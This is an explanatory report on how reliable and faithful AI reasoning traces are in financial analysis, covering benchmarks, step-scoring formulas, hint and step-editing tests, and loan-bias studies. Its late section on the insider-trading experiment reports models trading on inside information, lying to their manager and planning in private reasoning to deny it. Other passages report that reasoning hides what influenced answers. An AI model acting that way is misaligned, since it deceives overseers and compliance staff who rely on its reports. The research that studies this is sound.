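The BlackRock experiment still needs to be repeated on current models. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) comes closest, testing Claude Opus 4.5 on the PhraseBank sentences on which all annotators agreed. The model scored 0.933, above every OpenAI result in the BlackRock study, but Bisharat and Hean don't state whether its reasoning was on. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small ordinary model from 2024, so a stronger model has little room to do better on this test.

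Bisharat and Hean also compared models' sentiment scores with next-day stock returns after 221 earnings announcements. They found no significant link for any model, even those that matched the human labels almost perfectly. The PhraseBank labels record people's impressions of a sentence, so a model that agrees with them less often isn't necessarily a worse analyst.

A firm that wants thousands of headlines labelled consistently should write down its rules, add a few examples and try the cheapest reasoning setting first. If it wants to know what the news means for a company, the reasoned answer may be more useful, since it mentioned the airline's empty seats.

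## If the answer is right, are the steps right too?

When a strong model gets the right answer, its steps are usually sound, but not always. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 right answers that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave to hard physics questions. The steps contained an error in 24 of them, although only two of those errors undermined the argument. An analyst who plans to reuse a model's method next quarter still needs to know about such errors, because they may lead to a wrong answer when the figures change.

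### How wrong steps lead to right answers

Two mistakes can cancel out, like the misread share count and misplaced decimal point in the price-to-earnings example. A later operation can also hide a mistake. In an example from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), which generates problems that mix logic and arithmetic, a model wrote 26,047 instead of 25,913. The next step took the smaller of −69 and a very large number calculated from that figure, so the answer was −69 either way.

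Many terms in financial contracts give the same result for different inputs. For example, a hedge fund may collect no incentive fee unless its profit exceeds $6m. If the profit is $5m and a model calculates $2m, the model still gets the fee right. The same mistake would change the fee only in a year when the profit exceeded $6m.

A model can also fill in a step from memory when it should have worked it out. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied texts, describes a question about the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The texts didn't say where the team was. Qwen3.5-27B placed the club in a district of Stockholm from memory and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. A model could do the same with a well-known company's revenue, and the remembered figure would be right until the company restated its accounts.

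Sometimes a model gives a correct answer that doesn't follow from its steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution in which the model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and then writes *x* = 73, which is correct. The model may have seen the answer in training.

A later step can also correct an earlier one. In another example from Pham and colleagues, fraud means calling an item sound when the seller knows it is defective. A man sold a bicycle with faulty brakes but knew very little about its condition. Qwen3-8B first classified the sale as fraud, but its next step included the possibility that the seller had not known about the defect, and the model chose the right option. For a reviewer, a corrected error like this is much less worrying than a lucky guess.

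Decisions are especially easy to get right by accident because there are few options to choose from. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 205 invented problems in financial risk management. On one problem, GPT-6 Luna correctly decided to escalate the case even though it had converted the collateral wrongly and understated the lender's exposure.

A model can also calculate correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly calculated that a borrower had a 23.62% probability of default under stress. It then compared the 15% limit with the unstressed probability, 13.39%, and reported no breach.

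### How errors add up

Suppose each step in a calculation is right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and none are corrected. Then all *n* steps are right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 55% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

A model that is right 98% of the time at each step gets through ten steps without a mistake 82% of the time, and through thirty steps 55% of the time. To get a thirty-step valuation right 95% of the time, the model would need to be about 99.8% accurate at each step.

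These figures are too pessimistic for models that correct themselves. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how steps depend on one another in 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and argumentation. In the traces of reasoning models, most wrong steps did not feed into the final answer. The models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace, and when they corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right than the original. A language model judged which steps were wrong, and it made some mistakes.

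Yousefi and colleagues' results also suggest that strong models can handle long calculations. Their set has 175 standard problems and 30 longer ones, in which each result changes what follows. For example, a fall in the value of collateral may trigger a demand for cash. The company then has to borrow, which may breach a limit on its debt. A model passes only if every required part of its answer is right.

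| Model | Standard problems passed, % | Longer problems passed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 49.7 | 16.7 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 33.1 | 3.3 |

The two strongest models did at least as well on the longer problems as on the standard ones, but the scores of nearly all the smaller models fell sharply. The two sets differ in more than length, and 30 problems is a small sample, so we can't calculate an error rate per step from the table. On the standard problems, the number of results in a problem predicted failure more clearly than the length of its longest chain of steps. Strict marking probably explains part of this, because each extra result is another chance to fail.

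Counting correct steps can be misleading too. On one of the longer problems, DianJin-R1-7B got 24 of 25 results right. The wrong one was the amount the company could pay out, which the model gave as $2.4m instead of $0.4m.

### How FinChain scores the steps

Checking steps by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *FinChain*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, does this for finance. It covers 58 topics, from compound interest to crypto finance, with five templates for each. A template is a short program that inserts random numbers into a question and calculates every step of the solution. Because the numbers are random, a model can't have memorised the answers, although it may have memorised the formulas.

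Ten people with financial training reviewed the 290 templates and corrected the faults they found in 29 of them. The developers then generated ten questions from each template, 2,900 in all, and tested 26 models on them. The solutions are short, averaging two steps at the basic level and about four at the advanced level.

The scoring method, ChainEval, compares each step *i* of the reference solution with each step *j* of the model's solution. First, a program called a sentence encoder turns the text of each step into a list of numbers, *E*, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two steps is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

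*similarity*(*i*, *j*) = cos(*E*(*i*), *E*(*j*))

The second part compares the numerical results. If the reference step gives *a* and the model's step gives *b*:

*match*(*i*, *j*) = 1 if |*b* − *a*| / |*a*| ≤ 0.05, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying the two means that a well-worded step with a wrong number scores zero:

*pair score*(*i*, *j*) = *similarity*(*i*, *j*) × *match*(*i*, *j*)

A method called dynamic time warping then pairs steps from the two sequences, keeping them in order but letting one step pair with several. It chooses the pairing with the lowest total distance, where a higher score means a smaller distance.

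*step score* = 1 − *total cost* / *number of pairs*

Finally, ChainEval adds a small weight for the final answer, which also has a 5% margin:

*ChainEval* = 0.9 × *step score* + 0.1 × *final answer* (1 or 0)

### A worked example

One basic template asks for the compound interest on a deposit. Suppose an investor deposits $5,000 for two years at 4% a year, compounded quarterly. The reference solution has two steps:

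1. The future value is 5,000 × 1.01⁸ = $5,414.28.
2. The interest is 5,414.28 − 5,000 = $414.28.

The next table shows scores for five possible solutions. Each pair's cost is 1 minus its score. Where the numbers match, the assumed similarity is 0.85 for the first reference step and 0.80 for the second.

| Solution | Results of the steps | Step score | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method as the reference | 5,414.28; 414.28 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
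| Same method, with the quarterly rate and number of quarters as separate steps | 0.01; 8; 5,414.28; 414.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Growth rate first, then interest | 0.0829; 414.28 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Wrong future value, right answer | 5,814.28; 414.28 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Simple interest instead of compound | 5,400.00; 400.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

For the first solution, the costs are 0.15 and 0.20, so the step score is 1 − 0.35/2 = 0.825. ChainEval is then 0.9 × 0.825 + 0.1 = 0.84, so a perfect solution loses marks only because its wording differs from the reference.

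The second and third solutions are also correct, but they score about the same as the fourth, which contains a mistake. The third calculates that the deposit grows by 8.29% and multiplies this by $5,000. This method is valid, but the reference has no step with that result.

The last solution gets the highest score even though it wrongly uses simple interest instead of compound interest. Its future value is 0.3% too low and its interest 3.4% too low, both within the margin. A solution using simple interest would pass every one-year question this template can produce. FinChain's instructions to its reviewers list confusing the two kinds of interest as an example of a formula error.

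### What the models scored

The models in FinChain date from 2025 or earlier. The last column of this table is calculated from the published scores by removing the weight for the final answer.

| Model | Final answers right, % | ChainEval | Step score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.0 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.0 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
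| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 60.4 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.3 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6 | 55.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

GPT-5 got slightly fewer answers right than GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, but scored 1.7 points higher on the steps. GPT-5's solutions also shared considerably more of their wording with the reference solutions, which tends to raise the similarity scores, so its small lead may come only from this overlap.

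*FinChain* concludes that even the best models struggle with financial reasoning. The step scores are weak evidence for this, since a flawless solution to the deposit question could score 0.84 or 0.47 depending on how the model laid it out. Llama 3.1 8B got about half as many answers right as Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had a higher step score. Differences in layout and wording could easily produce that result.

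People also inspected the solutions to a random sample of 200 questions. They found no error in 80.5% of GPT-5-mini's solutions, almost exactly its share of correct final answers on the full benchmark. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they found no error in 70.5%, well below its 84.2% for final answers. Some of its correct answers may contain wrong steps, or the sample may have been harder than average.

### Did DeepSeek-R1 really get 71% wrong?

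DeepSeek-R1's score of 29.0% on FinChain is hard to believe, because the ordinary DeepSeek models scored about 84%. R1 also scored 89.8% on the easy problems of Tang and colleagues, which require similar calculations but allow much less error in the answer.

The test's settings are a better explanation. FinChain limited replies to 4,096 tokens for models that allowed a limit, and R1 used about 3,100 on average for Tang and colleagues' hard problems. Many of R1's replies on FinChain may therefore have been cut off before the answer. The scoring software also took the last number in each reply as the final answer. If a reply stopped halfway, or ended with a remark about "2 years", the software would have graded the wrong number.

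Qwen3-8B, which can also write out long reasoning, had the same problem. It scored 32.3%, about half the score of the older Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 reasons too, but OpenAI hides that text, so the software received only the worked solution. Running R1 again with a higher limit and a marked place for the answer would show whether its score reflects its ability. Until someone does, the score is weak evidence, and Fin-R1's poor result on the same test may have a similar cause.

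### How well does the measure work?

FinChain compared ChainEval's scores with ratings from financial experts, who assessed 100 solutions by five models. The experts rated the reasoning and the final answer separately, each from 1 to 5. ChainEval's scores had a rank correlation of 0.655 with the reasoning ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of shared wording, had a correlation of 0.434.

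But the experts' marks for the final answer correlated at more than 0.94 with their marks for reasoning, so on these short problems an expert's mark for the answer was a better guide to the reasoning than ChainEval was. The experts could see the reference answer, which may have made them mark the steps more generously when the final answer was correct.

The numerical check also matters less than you would expect from its place in the formula. Widening the margin from 5% to 75%, which would accept $100 when the correct figure is $400, lowered the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.59.

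FinChain borrows the 5% margin from auditing, where an error below 5% of a figure such as earnings often counts as immaterial, meaning too small to mislead readers of the accounts. This is a poor reason to accept a wrong method, because a method that is 3% off on one contract may be 30% off on the next.

In the hedge-fund fee example, an answer can pass even when the method is wrong. The soft-hurdle answer of $31.01m would pass because it is only 3.7% below the reference of $32.21m. The answers that came from using an 8% hurdle or charging the management fee on the opening balance would also pass. The step check would do better at catching the soft-hurdle error, because the incentive fee of $7.752m is 18% above its reference value.

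Arabov (2026), in *RusFinChain*, a Russian-language successor, replaces the sharp cut-off with a curve. If *δ* is the relative error, the numerical score is:

*score* = exp(−*δ*² / 2*σ*²)

Arabov sets *σ* to 0.05 for final answers and 0.15 for steps. An answer that is off by 5% scores 0.61, and the soft-hurdle answer would score 0.76. This is better than giving it full marks, but it still penalizes a different reading of a contract only as much as a small numerical error. Arabov also lets steps match in any order, which helps solutions that do the same calculations in a different sequence.

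The new scores correlate slightly better with final-answer accuracy than the old ones do, at about 0.48 compared with 0.38 to 0.46. That doesn't show they measure the steps better, because a method that ignored the steps and checked only the answer would do best on this test.

Arabov tested eight small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under the older scoring method, which allows a 15% margin of error on steps, they scored about 0.65 out of 1 on the steps but got only 29% of the final answers right. Some of this gap probably comes from the wider margin, which counts more wrong steps as correct.

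A wide margin can also hide mistakes in the answer key. Arabov's sample question asks what 50,000 roubles will grow to in two years at 7.5%, compounded quarterly. The printed solution gives the correct formula, 50,000 × 1.01875⁸, but the wrong result, 58,123.45 instead of about 58,011. The difference is only 0.2%, so a model with the correct answer would still pass and nobody would notice the mistake from the scores.

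### Steps that the documents don't support

Most financial work starts from documents, so a step also needs to agree with its source. Pham and colleagues tested this with general texts, such as encyclopedia articles and passages from logic exams. Ten models answered questions about the texts step by step. Annotators then checked 437 of the reasoning traces, marking each step as supported if it came from the text or followed logically from it, and as unsupported otherwise.

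Of the traces with at least one unsupported step in Pham and colleagues' study, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The share of right answers that had unsupported steps may be different, because that share also depends on the traces in which every step was sound. The 49.5% figure is also unlikely to hold for ordinary traces, because they deliberately chose difficult ones, on which three language models had disagreed about the labels, and excluded complex arithmetic. Among the physics solutions Yeadon and colleagues studied, 22% of those with an error reached the right answer.

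Reasoning steps fail in different ways depending on the type of task. On the encyclopedia questions, the most common fault was a claim that none of the supplied text supported. Other faults included facts attached to the wrong person or place and information wrongly described as missing. In financial filings, the equivalents would be an invented figure, the parent company's debt reported as the group's, and an existing lease note described as missing.

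Training that rewards only correct answers can leave more of a model's reasoning steps unsupported. When Pham and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model this way, its answers improved but the share of supported steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for supported steps raised the share to 74.6% and improved the answers further.

Researchers often call a step "faithful" when it passes one of these checks, but the word's meaning varies. FinChain uses it for agreement with a reference solution, and Pham and colleagues use it for support in the supplied texts. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses the clearer term "valid" for a trace whose intermediate steps are correct. None of these checks establishes whether the steps produced the answer. The step that placed the football club in Stockholm had no support in the texts, but it may well have led the model to the right airport.

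## Do the written steps show what produced the answer?

A model's written steps often leave out something that influenced its answer. They are more informative when the model needs them to reach the answer, as in a long calculation, than when it could have made the judgement without them. Most of the evidence comes from general questions. The tests on financial decisions cover loans, bankruptcy and a simulated stock trader.

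Nobody can yet determine the full reason for a large model's answer by examining its internals, so researchers test the faithfulness of the written steps by experiment. They either change a step and check whether the answer changes accordingly, or add something that could influence the answer, such as a hint, and check whether the written steps mention it.

### Changing a step

Suppose a company has revenue of $50m and costs of $44m, and an analyst asks for its profit margin. The model writes two steps:

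1. Profit is 50 − 44 = 6.
2. The margin is 6 / 50 = 12%.

A researcher changes the profit in the first step to 8, deletes the second step and lets the model continue. If the answer depends on the first step, the model should divide 8 by 50 and answer 16%.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, scored each step by how much changing it lowers the log-probability of the original answer:

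*step score* = log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r′*)

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the original answer (12%), *r* is the original trace, and *r′* is the trace with the changed step and whatever the model wrote after it. *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*) is the probability that the model answers *a* given *q* and *r*. The example below uses invented probabilities to show how the margin calculation might score.

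| What the model does | Probability of "12%" before | Probability of "12%" after | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works from the new profit and answers 16% | 0.98 | 0.05 | 2.98 |
| Answers 12% anyway | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

In the first row, the original answer has become about 20 times less likely. In the second, the changed step made almost no difference.

Neither score shows by itself whether the written steps produced the answer. Swaroop and colleagues replace the step with an irrelevant fact, so the probability may fall partly because the text no longer makes sense. A stricter test is to check that the answer changes to 16%, not just that it is no longer 12%. A low score could mean that the model didn't use the step, or that it corrected the 8 to 6 when subtracting 44 from 50. If the researcher leaves the later step "6 / 50 = 12%" in place, the model can also copy its answer from there.

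### Calculations and judgements

A model often can't finish a long calculation before it starts writing. If it needs the line "profit is 6" to work out the margin, that line helped to produce the answer. But a yes-or-no judgement takes only one token, and the model may have reached it before writing any reasons.

The average step scores in *LIFT* fit this explanation. They come from small models that the researchers fine-tuned only on final answers, without training them for faithfulness.

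| Model | Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the probability of a yes-or-no answer has less room to fall. If a model were certain of "yes" and the changed step left it completely unsure, the probability would drop from 1 to 0.5, for a score of 0.69. But the actual scores are far below even that. The steps also helped Mistral-7B less on these questions, raising its accuracy from 72% to 77%, compared with 8% to 50% on the arithmetic.

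*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast. The researchers put a mistake in one step, removed all the later ones, and measured how much of the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival disappeared. On arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B lost more than 96% of the lead. On logic problems, Llama lost 84% and DeepSeek-Coder 21%. Gemma 2 9B got 99% of the logic problems right, but the correct answer's lead grew by about half when the reasoning contained a mistake, so the written logic can't have produced those answers.

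In finance, written steps are more likely to be faithful for the quick ratios from the baijiu reports than for sentiment labels. Qwen3-235B got far more of the ratios right with a chain of thought than when it answered directly, so the steps must have contributed to many of the additional correct answers. GPT-4.1, by contrast, matched the human sentiment labels best when it wrote no steps.

Many assignments combine calculation and judgement. In a valuation, the arithmetic may depend entirely on the discount rate the model wrote down. But choosing 9% over 8% is a judgement, and a target price elsewhere in the prompt may have influenced it without appearing in the trace.

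### What happens when the planted reasoning is wrong?

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on 12 open reasoning models. Their 7,186 problems cover code, mathematics, logic, scientific tables, medical abstracts, law and reviews of research papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers inserted this argument at the start of the tested model's thinking and let that model continue.

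Let *o* be the model's ordinary output and *o′* its output after the planted argument. The test combines three conditions, each worth 1 if the model meets it and 0 if it doesn't:

*faithful* = *χ*(*o*) × *χ*(*o′*) × *κ*(*o*, *o′*)

The first two terms check that the reasoning, explanation and answer support the same conclusion, or that the model identifies the step it disagrees with and justifies the change. The third term, *κ*, checks that the planted argument changed either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer. The researchers counted only cases where the planted argument opposed the model's original conclusion.

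By this measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73.3% of its outputs faithful, compared with 27.5% for GPT-oss-120B. On average, only 28% of the outputs in mathematics were faithful, compared with 58% for scientific tables and 70% for law, which seems to contradict the idea that calculations are more faithful.

The contradiction mostly comes from different definitions of failure. Mathematical mistakes are easy to detect, so a model may read the planted "profit is 8", go back to 6 without comment and answer 12%. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction. It makes the trace misleading, because the stated profit of 8 doesn't match the margin that follows. But the answer may still depend on the corrected figure, and the step-changing tests measure that dependence.

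The third condition also penalises some good behaviour. A model fails if it openly rejects the planted mistake and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, yet an analyst would want that response. *RFEval* is therefore better for testing whether reasoning and answer stay consistent under interference than for estimating how often ordinary traces are misleading.

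Its results on training are easier to interpret because they compare versions of the same model. Adding reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because the usual rewards don't require the answer to follow from the reasoning.

### Planting a hint

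In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular option. The hint may be a remark that the user thinks the answer is C, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers check whether its written steps mention the hint.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed trace isn't necessarily a more complete account of what produced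 the answer. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the runs that included a hint. In those runs, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. When the hint appealed to the user's opinion, the models overall mentioned it only 53.9% of the time. This omission is worrying for a bank, where the person asking often has a preferred answer.

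A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking traces but only 28.6% of their final answers, so customers of providers that withhold the full trace might never see such a reference. The 87.5% figure is probably higher than the share of traces that admit the hint's influence, because the search also counts traces that only repeat the hint.

Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable either. Three ways of classifying Young's 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's 89.9% may therefore come partly from how the cases were classified.

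*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments in favour of option C, and those arguments might then determine its answer. A trace that gave only those arguments would be incomplete but not false. A reviewer can use such a trace to check the argument for a valuation, but not to find out whether a client's opinion influenced it.

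### Does it matter which answers researchers score?

Some studies score only the traces that led to a correct answer. Ye and colleagues did this to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task. In October 2026, Pan and Pan argued in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* that scoring only these traces biases the result.

Let *C* be 1 if the model got the original problem right and *A* be 1 if its answer changed correctly when the researchers changed an intermediate value. The bias from keeping only correct answers is:

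*gap* = Cov(*A*, *C*) / *P*(*C* = 1)

The covariance in the numerator is positive if the two successes tend to occur together. Pan and Pan gave GLM-5.3 1,000 artificial arithmetic problems, and their percentages imply these counts:

| Original problem | Changed problem right | Changed problem wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

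The figure was 58.1% for correct answers and 50.7% for all answers, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points. Only the 6.0- and 7.4-point gaps were statistically significant. Correct answers came disproportionately from problems with fewer operations, which explains some of the gap.

The formula is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems. The researchers posed the changed problem separately, and the model passed only if it calculated the new answer correctly. A model that is bad at arithmetic will tend to fail both versions, whether or not it relies on its written steps. The 7.4 points may therefore partly measure ability.

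A November 2026 study measured faithfulness in a way that doesn't require a right answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, used a strong language model to map which earlier steps logically support each later one. They then measured how much the prediction of each step depended on its supporting steps and how much on the rest of the text:

*unfaithfulness* = *dependence on other text* / *total dependence*

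In the margin example, the answer should depend on "6 / 50". If it depended more on an earlier remark that industry margins are usually about 12%, the score would rise.

Across five open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, they found no consistent link between this score and correctness, either on mathematics or on questions that combine several facts. *RFEval* likewise reports no statistically significant correlation between accuracy and faithfulness (0.09) after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. A bank therefore can't use a model's accuracy as evidence that its explanations are faithful.

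Unfaithful answers tended to be uncertain, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. Uncertainty could therefore help a reviewer decide which answers to examine first, but many providers don't return the probabilities that this measure of uncertainty requires.

### Explanations can still be useful

Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because researchers have nothing to score when a model ignores the hint. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

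They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short profiles of people and asked for a yes-or-no decision with an explanation. Five other models then predicted the decision on a similar profile, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

*gain* = (*accuracy with explanation* − *accuracy without*) / (1 − *accuracy without*)

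If an explanation raised the observers' accuracy from 70% to 78%, that would be 8 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 27%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when those models were stronger. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they gave the observers reasoning traces instead of explanations.

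Some explanations still led all five observers to the wrong prediction, in about 7% of cases for frontier models and up to 15% for the smallest ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men and spared four women, saying that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it took active measures and steered into the men.

These results can be reconciled with the hint tests. An explanation can be useful for prediction because it describes the main factors in a decision, yet omit a smaller factor that changes the result in a few cases, and in lending that smaller factor may matter most.

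### Tests on loans and bankruptcy

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 artificial loan applications to look for factors that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its reasoning. They made two versions of each application, differing in only one attribute, and asked a model to approve or reject each. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decisions on the two versions differed, its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of cases. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

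The 3.7-point shift is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 12.4% is harder to interpret because the model answered each version only once, so some decisions may have changed at random. In those cases, leaving religion out of the reasons would be accurate. Even so, a lender that copied the model's reasons into a rejection letter could not be sure they were the real ones.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested language models' predictions of company bankruptcy, loan repayment and whether finance professionals' licences would expire. They asked four small models whether each input, such as a financial ratio, would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the replies with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input actually moved the model's predictions. When the models also gave a reason, their replies matched the SHAP values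 29% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

This test is weaker evidence about reasoning models because the models gave their predictions without written steps and described each input's effect in a separate conversation. It therefore doesn't measure whether written steps show what produced an answer. The predictions were also only modestly better than chance. The test does show that asking a small model how it generally uses a ratio is a poor way to find out.

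### The insider-trading experiment

In the best-known financial example, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play Alpha, a trading system at an invented firm. Alpha received a tip about a merger that was not yet public, bought the shares and gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Fortune (2023) reported that the safety company Apollo Research showed the result at that year's AI summit in Britain. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* adds that the bot denied insider trading when asked directly.

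Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the experiment with seven open models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. They varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and applied different kinds of pressure. Models acting alone traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and they concealed or misrepresented the tip's role in 90.8% of their reports on those trades. Teams of three agents traded on it in 68.2% of runs and were about as likely as models acting alone to hide the reason.

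In one example, Llama 3.1 70B acknowledged in its private reasoning that it had used inside information and planned to deny it. Its message to the manager then credited market trends and technical indicators. A compliance officer who could read the private reasoning would have caught the lie, but one who saw only the report would not. Relying on such admissions is risky, though, because Anthropic's result on rewarded hints shows that training can produce models that exploit something without mentioning it.

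Researchers disagree about what the experiment proves. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that the prompt in the 2023 version supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, but didn't tell GPT-4 to lie. GPT-4's word choice was also partly random, so a false report doesn't show that the false answer was the more likely one.

Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B and measured their preferences before they answered. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. The models were therefore sensitive to whether their answer could mislead someone, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. The experiment doesn't show that the models had a deceptive goal of their own, though the report in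 the bank's records is false whether or not they did.

### What would a test for financial analysis need?

The loan, bankruptcy and insider-trading results come from financial settings. The step-changing and hint experiments use general material, such as school arithmetic and exams in law and science. The prediction study covers mostly non-financial topics, though it includes bank marketing and personal income. None of these tasks resembles reading a company's accounts and valuing the business.

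A closer test would use the accounts of invented companies, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. For calculations, researchers could change one figure in the trace, such as operating profit, and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. If the model openly corrects the changed figure, they shouldn't count that as a failure. They should include wrong answers as well as right ones, because an analyst most needs the trace to show how the model reached its answer when that answer is wrong.

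For judgements, researchers could plant influences that analysts meet at work, such as a client's hoped-for share price or the firm's previous recommendation. They would need to run each case several times with and without the influence, to separate its effect from chance. They should then check the full trace, the summary and the final memo separately, since many readers see only the memo.

Outside researchers can properly test the effect of editing a model's reasoning only with open models, because closed models often have safeguards that prevent users from doing so, as Han and colleagues note. With any model, a bank can still add material to its own prompts that might sway the answer, then compare the answers with the reasons the model gives.

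## What goes wrong with real documents and long assignments?

When a model has to find its own inputs, it often uses the wrong figure, overlooks a relevant document or fails to notice that something is missing. The arithmetic that follows is usually right, so the wrong answer looks correct.

Exam questions hide this weakness because they supply the data and state the assumptions. Researchers have exposed it by removing information from exam questions, giving models full financial statements and folders of mixed documents, and assigning them deal work that takes a professional several days.

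### Questions with a missing condition

*RealFin* includes 842 questions that lack something needed for a definite answer. The paper starts with 1,178 complete questions, written in English in the style of the CFA exams or in Chinese in the style of China's accountancy exams. It then removes a condition, such as the applicable accounting standard, the valuation method or a limit in a loan contract, from many of them. Two annotators checked that each altered question still made sense but no longer had a single answer.

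One altered question asks how far a bond's yield will fall but doesn't give the bond's starting price or yield. The options are 10, 20, 25 and 30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). GPT-5.1-mini chose 25, the answer in the key, and rated its confidence at 85 out of 100. When the researchers replaced that option with "none of the above", the model wrote that it couldn't answer the question and then chose 20.

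The researchers scored the incomplete questions in two ways. The first kept the original answer as the correct one, which rewards lucky guesses. Under this method, GPT-5.1-mini scored higher on the incomplete English questions (89.0%) than on the complete ones (80.6%), which can't mean that it noticed the missing information. The second method made "none of the above" the correct answer. The table shows the scores in percent.

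| Model | English, original answer | English, "none of the above" | Chinese, original answer | Chinese, "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 86.3 | 56.9 | 80.0 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 72.8 | 66.9 | 77.5 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.1-mini | 89.0 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.2 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |

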